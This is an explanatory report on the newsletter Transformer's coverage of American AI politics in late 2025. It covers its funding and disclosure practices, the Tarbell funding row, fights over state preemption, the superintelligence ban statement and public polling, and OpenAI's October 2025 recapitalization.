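# Transformer's coverage of AI politics, October to December 2025

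## Transformer and American AI politics in autumn 2025

Transformer is an online newsletter about the power and politics of advanced artificial intelligence. It shares only its name with the neural network design behind most chatbots. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, edits it from London, though much of what it covers happens in Washington and the American state capitals. In the last three months of 2025, the newsletter followed several fights over whether Congress, the states or no one should regulate AI companies. In all of them, people argued about whether AI safety advocates were losing or gaining political ground. These advocates are people and groups who want rules against severe harms from advanced AI, including humans losing control of it. Hashim both reported on that argument and took part in it, and his newsletter depends on donors who also fund AI safety work.

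### From private email to small newsroom

Transformer began as a private weekly summary that Hashim sent to hundreds of AI professionals, some of them in government. When he opened it to the public, he described it in the launch post as a briefing for policymakers, "focused on AI safety". It stayed mostly a one-person weekly until September 2025, when Hashim relaunched it with a staff. In the relaunch announcement, he introduced Jasper Jackson, from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, as managing editor. Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had written for Vox and Wired, became the reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jamie Condliffe, formerly of the New York Times, took charge of a new section for outside opinion.

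Transformer was still a small operation, which Hashim described as a "three-person newsroom" in *The unseen acceleration* (2025), its last briefing of the year. In an April 2026 job advertisement, Transformer reported just over 11,000 subscribers, with particular growth in Washington. Hashim wants readers there because he has always aimed the newsletter at people who make decisions about AI.

Transformer's coverage centers on its Friday briefing. Each issue opens with the week's three main stories, followed by a column, usually by Hashim, labeled "The Big Story". Dozens of news items follow under headings such as Policy, Influence (lobbying and campaign money) and Research. Most are a sentence or two long, and many relay other outlets' reporting. Issues often end with a meme.

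The columns are blunt. After the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked Pope Leo XIV in November for urging AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, Hashim argued in Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* that the industry would be wise to hide its worst side again. A month later, in Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*, he described the Trump administration as driving a "clown car".

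Transformer's original reporting mostly appears outside the briefing. Its policy page lists eleven pieces between October 23 and December 22. Hashim has a byline on six, including one that published a leaked draft of President Trump's order against state AI laws. Freelancers and outside contributors wrote the other five. Issie Lapowsky, for instance, broke the news that New York's governor wanted to replace the text of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety bill, with California's. The staff also write explainers, such as *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, on how the company changed its ownership structure in October.

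Hashim openly takes a position on AI's potential impact. On Transformer's About page, the staff say they all believe there is a "non-negligible chance" that AI will soon reshape society radically, and a chance that it could endanger society on a large scale. They say they don't know how likely either is, and they promise room for disagreement. There is some evidence that they keep that promise. In early December, Transformer promoted an article called *The perils of AI safety's insularity* on Bluesky, and in its last briefing of the year, two people worried about AI argued sharply over whether to halt data center construction.

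Hashim is an insider in this world, but he knows how odd it can look from outside. He spent an October weekend at The Curve, a conference for people preoccupied with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in every area), and wrote in Transformer's *We’re all behind The Curve* that leaving it "felt like coming back from the Moon". Before Transformer, he was head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of its adherents rank the dangers of AI among the most important problems.

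### Who pays, and what readers learn about it

Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, the foundation that manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving late in 2025. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that also pays early-career reporters to work in other newsrooms, publishes the newsletter. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and organized the October call for a ban on superintelligence, has given Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical article from November 2025.

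Transformer has stricter editorial rules than many small publications. Under its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), funders have no part in choosing or reviewing stories. The newsletter takes no advertising or sponsorship, and staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works at an AI company may not cover that company. A writer who reports on a funder, or quotes someone who works for one, must disclose the connection.

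In practice, Transformer does make these disclosures. In September, in Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*, Hashim quoted a Future of Life Institute official on a Senate bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. He thought the official was "perhaps overstating it" but broadly right, and disclosed in the next sentence that the institute helped fund his publisher. Transformer's October 3 briefing, *OpenAI's descent into slop*, first went out without a disclosure on an item about Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding both AI progress and AI safety. The staff added one the same day and noted the change at the foot of the issue. In December they attached a disclosure to a quotation from Coefficient Giving's chief executive.

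The rule has two gaps, though. It applies only when a funder appears in a story, and most of Transformer's stories concern causes its funders care about without naming the funders. It also covers only financial and romantic ties. The policy specifically exempts friendships, a common newsroom practice that matters more in a field where reporters and sources spend weekends at the same conferences.

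Transformer's independence from its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, is harder to judge. Its staff describe it as editorially independent. Tarbell's donation page calls it "an in-house publication", and Hashim sits on Tarbell's leadership team. Many newspapers have worked close to their owners, but outsiders can check how well this arrangement works only by reading the coverage.

### The row over Tarbell

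In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC. Hashim made the company's subpoenas to nonprofits one of the three lead items in his October 17 Transformer briefing, *A deal not worth making*.

The news site Semafor made the complaint public on December 7. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting itself. The NBC journalist was a fellow of Tarbell, which took money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure. Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have also taken Tarbell fellows. Semafor had taken one too, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

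Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the center keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what fellows write, and that it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He called it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting and had not addressed its findings. Coefficient Giving's communications director also denied any involvement in coverage decisions. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company backed this up, saying that fellows answer to editors at the host newsroom. OpenAI declined to comment.

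OpenAI was right on the narrow question, because readers of the NBC story had good reason to want to know about the connection. NBC conceded this by adding the note. Neither the Semafor article nor the earlier one in the Washington Examiner contains evidence for the larger suspicion that donors steer what fellows write. Tani credited the fellows with "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some of them critical of Anthropic, the AI company closest to the safety movement.

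The stronger criticism is that donors can shift coverage without steering any reporter's work. If they pay for reporters on one beat while newsrooms shrink elsewhere, the public will read more about that beat. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC announced major layoffs in October, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary someone else paid. Tarbell's program had meanwhile grown from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025. Tani's view was similar. With trust in the media at a record low, he wrote, editors "may want to think twice" about reporters paid by an organization with a point of view.

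This applies more strongly to Transformer than to the fellows. A fellow at Bloomberg has a Bloomberg editor who stands between the copy and the donor, while Transformer's editor helps run the organization that publishes him.

Hashim and Ford gave the affair four short items in the December 12 briefing. They identified Tarbell as their publisher, mentioned "potential conflicts of interest" and quoted Crosson's defense. They also reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, and people associated with the industry's new election groups had quickly amplified the Semafor article. They did not mention that the Future of Life Institute was a subject of the NBC story and also a funder of the reporter's fellowship, which was what made OpenAI's complaint reasonable. The digest was long and had little space for each story, but this story was about disclosure, and Hashim had disclosed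 the same donor without prompting in September.

### The politics behind the quarrel

Sacks, a venture capitalist before he became Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar, had taken a side well before Semafor published its article. In November, Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion plot by a shadow network of effective altruists. Semafor's article about safety donors paying the wages of AI reporters suited his argument very well.

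The White House's main aim in AI law was to stop the states from regulating AI. The legal tool is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The administration's allies in Congress first tried a moratorium, which would have banned state AI regulation for a period of years without setting a federal standard in its place. In May 2025, House Republicans added it to their budget bill and the House passed the bill. In late June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision could stay in. The fight then intensified, as Hashim recounted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. A group with funding from Meta announced a seven-figure advertising campaign for the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, attacked it in the Washington Post, and several Republican senators also opposed it.

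On Monday, June 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of those Republicans, announced a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium. Hashim then wrote on Twitter that the AI safety world might need to reckon with "how it keeps losing every single major policy fight". Within a day Blackburn had pulled out of the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill, despite the industry's financial backing for it. The margin somewhat overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was certain to fail. That Friday, in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Hashim acknowledged his embarrassment over the post.

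California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, according to *The AI Top 10* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Winston & Strawn. The law requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to publish their safety policies and report critical safety problems to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employees who disclose dangers. Hashim stressed that companies must now follow the policies they publish, which had been voluntary promises that some of them seemed to ignore. Anthropic had endorsed the bill. Transformer's staff asked every other frontier developer to do the same, and none did.

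Hashim called SB 53 the first AI safety legislation in the United States and took it as a sign that "AI safety advocates can get things done", a very different view from his tweet in June. But he agreed that the law was "hardly burdensome", and companies had worked to weaken it before it passed. The movement could still be losing overall, since this was a modest bill in one friendly state.

Cruz and the industry kept pushing for preemption through the autumn, and its supporters tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill that often includes unrelated measures. The industry also prepared for the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the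 best known of these, Leading the Future. On the other side, two state legislators behind AI safety bills, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, announced runs for Congress. Hashim wrote in *The AI midterms have already begun* that their campaigns would test whether standing for AI safety attracts grassroots support or just gets a candidate "crushed by tech company money".

Delaware's attorney general cleared OpenAI's new ownership structure on October 28, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Trump signed his order against state AI laws on December 11. A photograph accompanying *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), shows Sacks and Cruz beside him in the Oval Office. New York's RAISE Act became law on December 19, and its sponsor celebrated in the New York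 State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

### Events and coverage, October to December 2025

| Date | Event | Transformer's piece |
|---|---|---|
| October 3 | First briefing after Newsom's signing of SB 53 on September 29 | *OpenAI's descent into slop* |
| By October 10 | The Senate includes in the NDAA the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for advanced chips | *We’re all behind The Curve* |
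| By October 17 | AI safety advocates debate whether to strike a deal on preemption | *A deal not worth making* |
| October 22 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a call to ban superintelligence | News article, listed in *The AI midterms have already begun* |
| By October 24 | Wiener and Bores announce their campaigns for Congress | *The AI midterms have already begun* |
| October 28 | OpenAI completes its recapitalization | *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* |
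| By November 14 | An advocacy group linked to Leading the Future, Build American AI, names its director | *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* |
| November 19 | Trump's draft order on state AI laws leaks | *Exclusive: Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption* |
| By November 21 | Supporters of preemption renew their push | *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round* |
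| By December 3 | The second attempt to pass preemption in Congress fails | *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* |
| December 7 | Semafor reports OpenAI's complaint about Tarbell | Items in *We’re in the dumbest timeline* (December 12) |
| December 11 | News breaks that Governor Kathy Hochul wants to rewrite the RAISE Act | Lapowsky's exclusive on the planned rewrite |
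| December 11 | Trump signs the order on state AI laws | *We’re in the dumbest timeline* (December 12) |
| December 19 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act | *The unseen acceleration*, sent out before the signing |
| December 22 | AI safety advocates look to the Pope for support | *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* |

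## Was AI safety losing political support?

In autumn 2025, AI safety advocates were losing support in the White House while the public was growing more hostile to AI. Commentators have called both of these opposing changes a "vibe shift".

The phrase "vibe shift" predates Transformer's use of it. Around the end of 2024, Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an essay for technology investors and entrepreneurs, applied it to the cooling debate over existential risk. Among the reasons it gave were that governments had begun testing models, many predicted dangers had not appeared, and companies were adjusting to Trump's return. The essayist Rohit Krishnan gave a similar account in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*. By August 2026, the phrase had come to describe a shift in the opposite direction, and *The AI Safety Vibe Shift* (Wright and Krueger, 2026) discussed whether a pause in AI development was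 near.

Transformer came closest to the phrase on November 21, in *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round*. Hashim quoted Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher and writer, who thought supporters of preemption were hurrying because "the vibes shift further and further anti-AI". Hashim agreed that the backlash against AI had grown since June.

### Officials turn away

Governments had been losing enthusiasm for AI safety all year. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but the Paris summit in the same series, in early 2025, was called the "AI Action Summit", and Vice President JD Vance told the audience there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, noted that the G7's statement on AI that summer did not contain the word "safety".

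In October the White House and Anthropic quarrelled in public. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech he had given at The Curve, in which he said AI companies were growing powerful systems they did not fully understand. He compared this to a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and says it is a hammer. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people into supporting rules that would benefit it. He said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting startups.

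When Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, defended Anthropic, Sacks took this as proof that Wiener and Anthropic were working together for the left. Sacks later wrote that Anthropic was not a White House target, and attached a long list of its offenses against the administration. The feud continued into the next week. Hashim reported on October 24 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a statement stressing how much he and the administration agreed on.

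Sacks was right that Anthropic had supported state rules, since it had endorsed SB 53. His explanation, that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture to hurt its rivals, is less convincing, because SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, including Anthropic, but not to most startups. Air Street Press had also rejected the capture theory well before the quarrel. If big companies wanted regulation to hurt their rivals, they should have welcomed SB 1047, California's earlier and more sweeping bill, but they opposed it or lobbied to weaken it.

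Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI under Sacks, made a milder criticism that is harder to dismiss. He said many safety organizations had smart people, some of them his friends, doing good technical work. But he thought they lacked "epistemic humility" about their biases and hired too narrow a range of people, and that this tainted the work. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, cites a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts likewise named insularity as one of their community's biggest mistakes.

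On November 12 Transformer also published *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, an essay by Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She took the loss of official interest as a given, and suggested that advocates keep trying to persuade officials and the public but also look for measures that governments might want for other reasons. AI-assisted vaccine development, for example, would suit a government interested in growth and would also help against pathogens designed with AI. Preparing for AI-enabled attacks on power or water systems makes sense whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction. She warned against passing off safety measures as something else.

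Whittlestone also advised drafting regulations and keeping them ready, because an accident or a startling new capability could revive interest within months. This was good advice. In May 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described officials reconsidering their views after the arrival of a new frontier model. By then, Sacks had announced that he was stepping away from his White House role, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026).

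### The argument over a deal

Hashim thought the public mood gave AI safety advocates a strong bargaining position. In his October 17 column, he argued against giving up that position in a preemption deal that two writers he respected had just proposed.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, was the first to outline a trade, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* on October 2. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks. Developers of widely used chatbots would have to publish the rules they set for their models' behavior, including any changes for children. In return, states could pass no new laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or disclosure for three years. General laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would still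 apply to AI, and the disclosure duties would remain in force after the three years ended. Ball (2025) turned the plan into a draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*.

Ball worried that states were regulating too much, too early. A week later, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argued that safety advocates were about to lose influence, which Ball had not argued in his essay.

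Leicht argued that voters were encountering AI as a threat to jobs and children, and he saw nothing that would draw their attention to frontier risks. He granted that an anti-AI public would help safety advocates against "accelerationists", who want AI to advance quickly. But he expected both camps to become minor players as unions, child safety groups and party strategists took over the subject. A coalition against the moratorium had been easy to build because the moratorium threatened state laws that each group wanted to keep. The same allies would have little reason to defend a frontier safety clause in a bill about jobs, and negotiators could drop the clause to win a few more votes.

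He thought the industry's super PAC would make matters worse even if it never won an election. Its staff could call congressional offices, mention their $100 million and read out a list of groups to avoid. Lawmakers might defy them over child safety, which voters care about, but probably not over frontier safety. Eventually the child safety groups might decide that they too were better off without the AI safety people.

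So Leicht wanted a deal before the midterms, with more concessions than Ball had offered. He asked for something like light testing of models before release, or minimal regulation of the companies themselves. He wanted the talks to start privately. Groups that could not risk upsetting their allies could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal.

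Hashim called this "a terrible idea" and gave three reasons:

- **The threat was overstated.** Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Hashim saw little evidence that Fairshake had swung elections. He thought its influence was arguably mostly marketing.
- **The deal could not pass.** It would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and every exemption added to win Democrats would lose Republicans.
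- **Allies would feel betrayed.** Critics already painted AI safety people as conniving and close to industry. Dropping the rest of the coalition would prove them right and make future coalitions harder to build.

He did want a federal law soon, and his counteroffer was a deal limited to frontier safety. Congress would pass transparency rules, establish the government's AI testing center, CAISI, in law, and perhaps require testing. States would lose only the power to regulate those matters, so child safety and labor groups would give up nothing.

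Hashim's reply about super PACs does not really answer Leicht. Even if Fairshake's power was mostly marketing, the marketing still worked on nervous lawmakers, which is enough for Leicht's scenario. Hashim had the better argument about betrayal. Groups that voice reservations in public and drop them in private are deceiving their allies, who are likely to hear about it. The allies also had something to lose. That same week, California's governor signed a law requiring companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a bot. Ball's plan probably would have prevented other states from copying it for three years.

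Leicht and Hashim agreed that more prominent issues would overshadow frontier safety. Leicht concluded that advocates should settle early, and Hashim that they would need allies. Who was right depends on whether those allies would use their influence to support frontier safety, and by spring 2026 Hashim had doubts. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, he described traditional safety concerns as "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had just proposed to halt data center construction until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and electricity prices. Sanders spoke at length about existential risk when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity costs.

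Leicht had predicted something close to this, and Hashim quoted his prediction. He still thought populism might be the only way to get attention for existential risk, because he considered strong rules designed by experts even less likely. In June 2026, Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* discussed another federal compromise and repeated Leicht's warning that waiting for a better one would waste precious time. In *The Flood*, Leicht wondered how many sponsors the coalition's opposition had scared away from a federal bill, though he acknowledged that neither strategy was unreasonable.

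### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, five days after Hashim's column, the Future of Life Institute gave him some evidence that the coalition was broad. It released a 30-word statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories said the prohibition should stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

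The signatories were intellectually diverse, a quality Krishnan had complained that safety groups lacked. They included Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, also signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the musician will.i.am.

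Hashim covered the launch in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, and disclosed that the institute gives money to his publisher. He read the statement as a sign of a growing coalition that was particularly strong on the religious right. He thought the most telling name there was Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump backer. He contrasted this with the White House, where Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk. Hashim concluded that the divide between the public and the people in charge "has never been clearer".

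His evidence about public opinion was a poll that the institute had commissioned to accompany the statement. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted between September 29 and October 5. In the survey, 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% said it should be developed only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Nearly three-quarters wanted advanced AI to be developed slowly under heavy regulation, and 5% wanted no regulation. Most respondents also rated extinction and loss of control as a "very good reason" not to build superhuman AI.

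Transformer put the 30% under its headline, but 64% is the better measure of support for the statement, because the signatories did not ask for a permanent ban. The ratings of extinction and loss of control deserve more caution, because people who agree that a danger on a pollster's list is serious might never have brought it up themselves. Half of respondents also expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, according to the fuller report from the Future of Life Institute (2025).

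Pollsters with no stake in the issue found much the same mood as the advocacy group did. Their results are harder to discount, even for someone like Sacks, who blamed donors for the public's distrust of AI. Transformer reported in October that a Pew survey of 25 countries had found more people concerned than excited about AI, which safety donors in America can hardly have caused. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cited a Gallup finding that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

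The 30-word statement drew objections because it does not say who would decide that scientists had reached consensus or who would enforce the ban. Some critics added that nobody knew how to implement such a ban, and that trying could have large unintended consequences. Supporters answered that nobody knew how to build superintelligence safely either, and that continuing anyway was riskier. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, considered it a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers say might kill everyone. He said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

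Ball's bill would instead make companies explain themselves. He thought detailed government rules on frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solved. One of his examples was Safe Superintelligence, a startup that plans to release no product until it reaches superintelligence. Ball wanted it to tell the public how it was handling the risks, but would not have stopped it. Disclosure is much easier to enforce than a worldwide ban, but it would do nothing about a company that truthfully disclosed an inadequate plan.

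Some people also suspected that talk of superintelligence helps companies sell products. O'Brien (2025) raised this with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. Tegmark agreed that plenty of AI was "overhyped", but said the technology had moved faster over four years than most people predicted. He had written to the heads of the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign. He hoped to stigmatize the race until the US government stepped in. The institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause in training more powerful models had not slowed any major AI company, and its best-known signatory, Elon Musk, was quietly founding an AI company at the time.

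### How much of the right was worried about AI safety?

The same week, Transformer published Nicky Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, a long article on conservative opposition to AI. Woolf showed that Trump's populist supporters had real power in the moratorium fight. For example, Senator Blackburn's compromise collapsed after Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage.

The headline overstates what the article shows. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf she wanted "light touch" regulation with protections for children. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected that the moratorium violated states' rights. A group of Christian ministers had written to the White House in May to urge caution, but they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" and explicitly said it should not slow down. The view closest to the superintelligence statement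 came from Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast and considers it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. Most of the others wanted to protect children or states' rights. Several of the optimists in the piece also worked for groups that campaign for AI safeguards.

Two weeks later, Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025) reported that the populists were losing momentum because Trump had embraced AI and the companies behind it. This is compatible with Woolf's reporting, since the populists could block a bill in Congress without being able to get the White House to write one.

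In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter asking him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). This went much further than asking him to leave the states alone, and the signatories justified it with standard AI safety concerns, including bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. However, even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* also traced the campaign of Humans First, the conservative group that organized the letter, back to effective altruists, which is unlikely to reassure people who already suspect that donors are behind the backlash.

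### From inside game to mass movement

If the public supported them, safety advocates could try to organize it. Alys Key reported on this idea in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* on November 28. Advocates had mostly worked inside AI companies, governments and think tanks. They had won some victories, but Trump had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. Campaigners at groups such as PauseAI wanted to copy the climate movement instead. Michael Trazzi had gone on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore.

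In September, Leicht had argued against building a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He expected such a movement to simplify its message and eventually demand bad policy, and he feared that reasonable organizations would suffer by association with cranks. Key's article opened with such a case, in which OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown after a threat that the authorities linked to an activist. PauseAI and the activist's group, Stop AI, condemned violence.

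Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Key that confrontational protest can help moderates but that violence can discredit everyone. In its research, her group credits Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades with raising the profile of home insulation. Rogers also said that climate campaigners all want to limit warming, while screenwriters, neighbors of data centers and people afraid of extinction have no such common goal.

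That problem remained in April 2026. Transformer counted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people at a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March. By then an NBC News poll had found that American voters' net view of AI was worse than their view of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Yet in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. This result is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's poll. Many Americans agree that extinction is a good reason not to build superintelligence, but they worry more about other things.

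In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) still described Americans' views of AI as mixed. The superintelligence statement had more than 50,000 signatures in autumn 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and the count on the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page later passed 71,000.

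## OpenAI's recapitalization and the industry's election money

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI finished its recapitalization, a change in who owns the company and what the owners can earn from it. The deal removed the biggest obstacles to selling its shares to the public. Around the same time, OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign against politicians who wanted to regulate AI. The industry got most of what it wanted from the deal. The campaign's first target lost his election, but the attacks on him made AI national news.

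### From profit caps to ordinary shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money, but capped what investors could earn. Luigi Zingales, a business professor at the University of Chicago, put the cap at 100 times the sum invested. The nonprofit ran the business and would receive everything above the caps.

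In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement and have a public benefit corporation run the business. Such a corporation is for-profit, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so they had the power to object. After pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, though it still planned to scrap the profit caps. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

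Transformer's *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?* noted at the time that OpenAI had not defined "control", and guessed that it meant a majority of the votes. In the end the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the shares, worth around $130 billion. Microsoft holds about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%, according to Caixin Global's *GPT Weekly* (2025). The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock that gives it alone the right to appoint directors.

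Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who had urged the attorneys general to block the plan, compares the three arrangements:

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
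| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | About $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |

The last row matters most for Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, which left OpenAI free not to commercialize it. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new deal, Microsoft keeps access through 2032, including to any models that an independent panel verifies as AGI. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

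### What the nonprofit controls

The Foundation's strongest powers are over safety. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can order changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may attend all the company's board meetings but may not sit on its board.

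California also gets continuing oversight of OpenAI. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a weakening of its own special shares. The state can hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year.

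The Foundation has less power over the rest of the business. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although they may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that only the nonprofit could remove directors, but the documents from both states give it sole power only to appoint them. If every share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26% is too small to block a removal, but removing a director without its support would take the votes of Microsoft and nearly every other shareholder.

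In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" and that no company in the industry had stronger mission-focused governance. He added that the Foundation would have more to give away as the company grew, and that the Foundation would start with $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was also satisfied. Her office had hired its own financial adviser for the review, and the Delaware Department of Justice said her conditions would keep the public safety mission first throughout OpenAI. In the 80,000 Hours interview *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer argued that the agreements gave the two states "additional hooks" for regulating the company.

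Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers, because the two boards have almost the same members. At the time of the deal, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who wasn't also on the company's board. OpenAI promised to add a second such director within a year. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign against the plan, thought this overlap badly undermined the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors. Lovely also questioned the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. Altman is an employee, and three others run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its success. These four make up half of the eight-person board, but the board decides who counts as independent.

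Another former employee, Todor Markov, replied that the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to its mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on an elected official who is willing to sue one of the most important companies in the American economy. Taylor's claim of control is fair on safety, since the nonprofit can stop a release. On most other matters, the nonprofit can do little except choose the company's directors, nearly all of whom currently sit on its own board.

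### The price of the caps

Whether the Foundation got a fair price for the profit caps depends on how large OpenAI becomes. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time of the deal. The nonprofit's old 2% stake would have been worth about $10 billion, so its new 26% stake is worth far more on paper.

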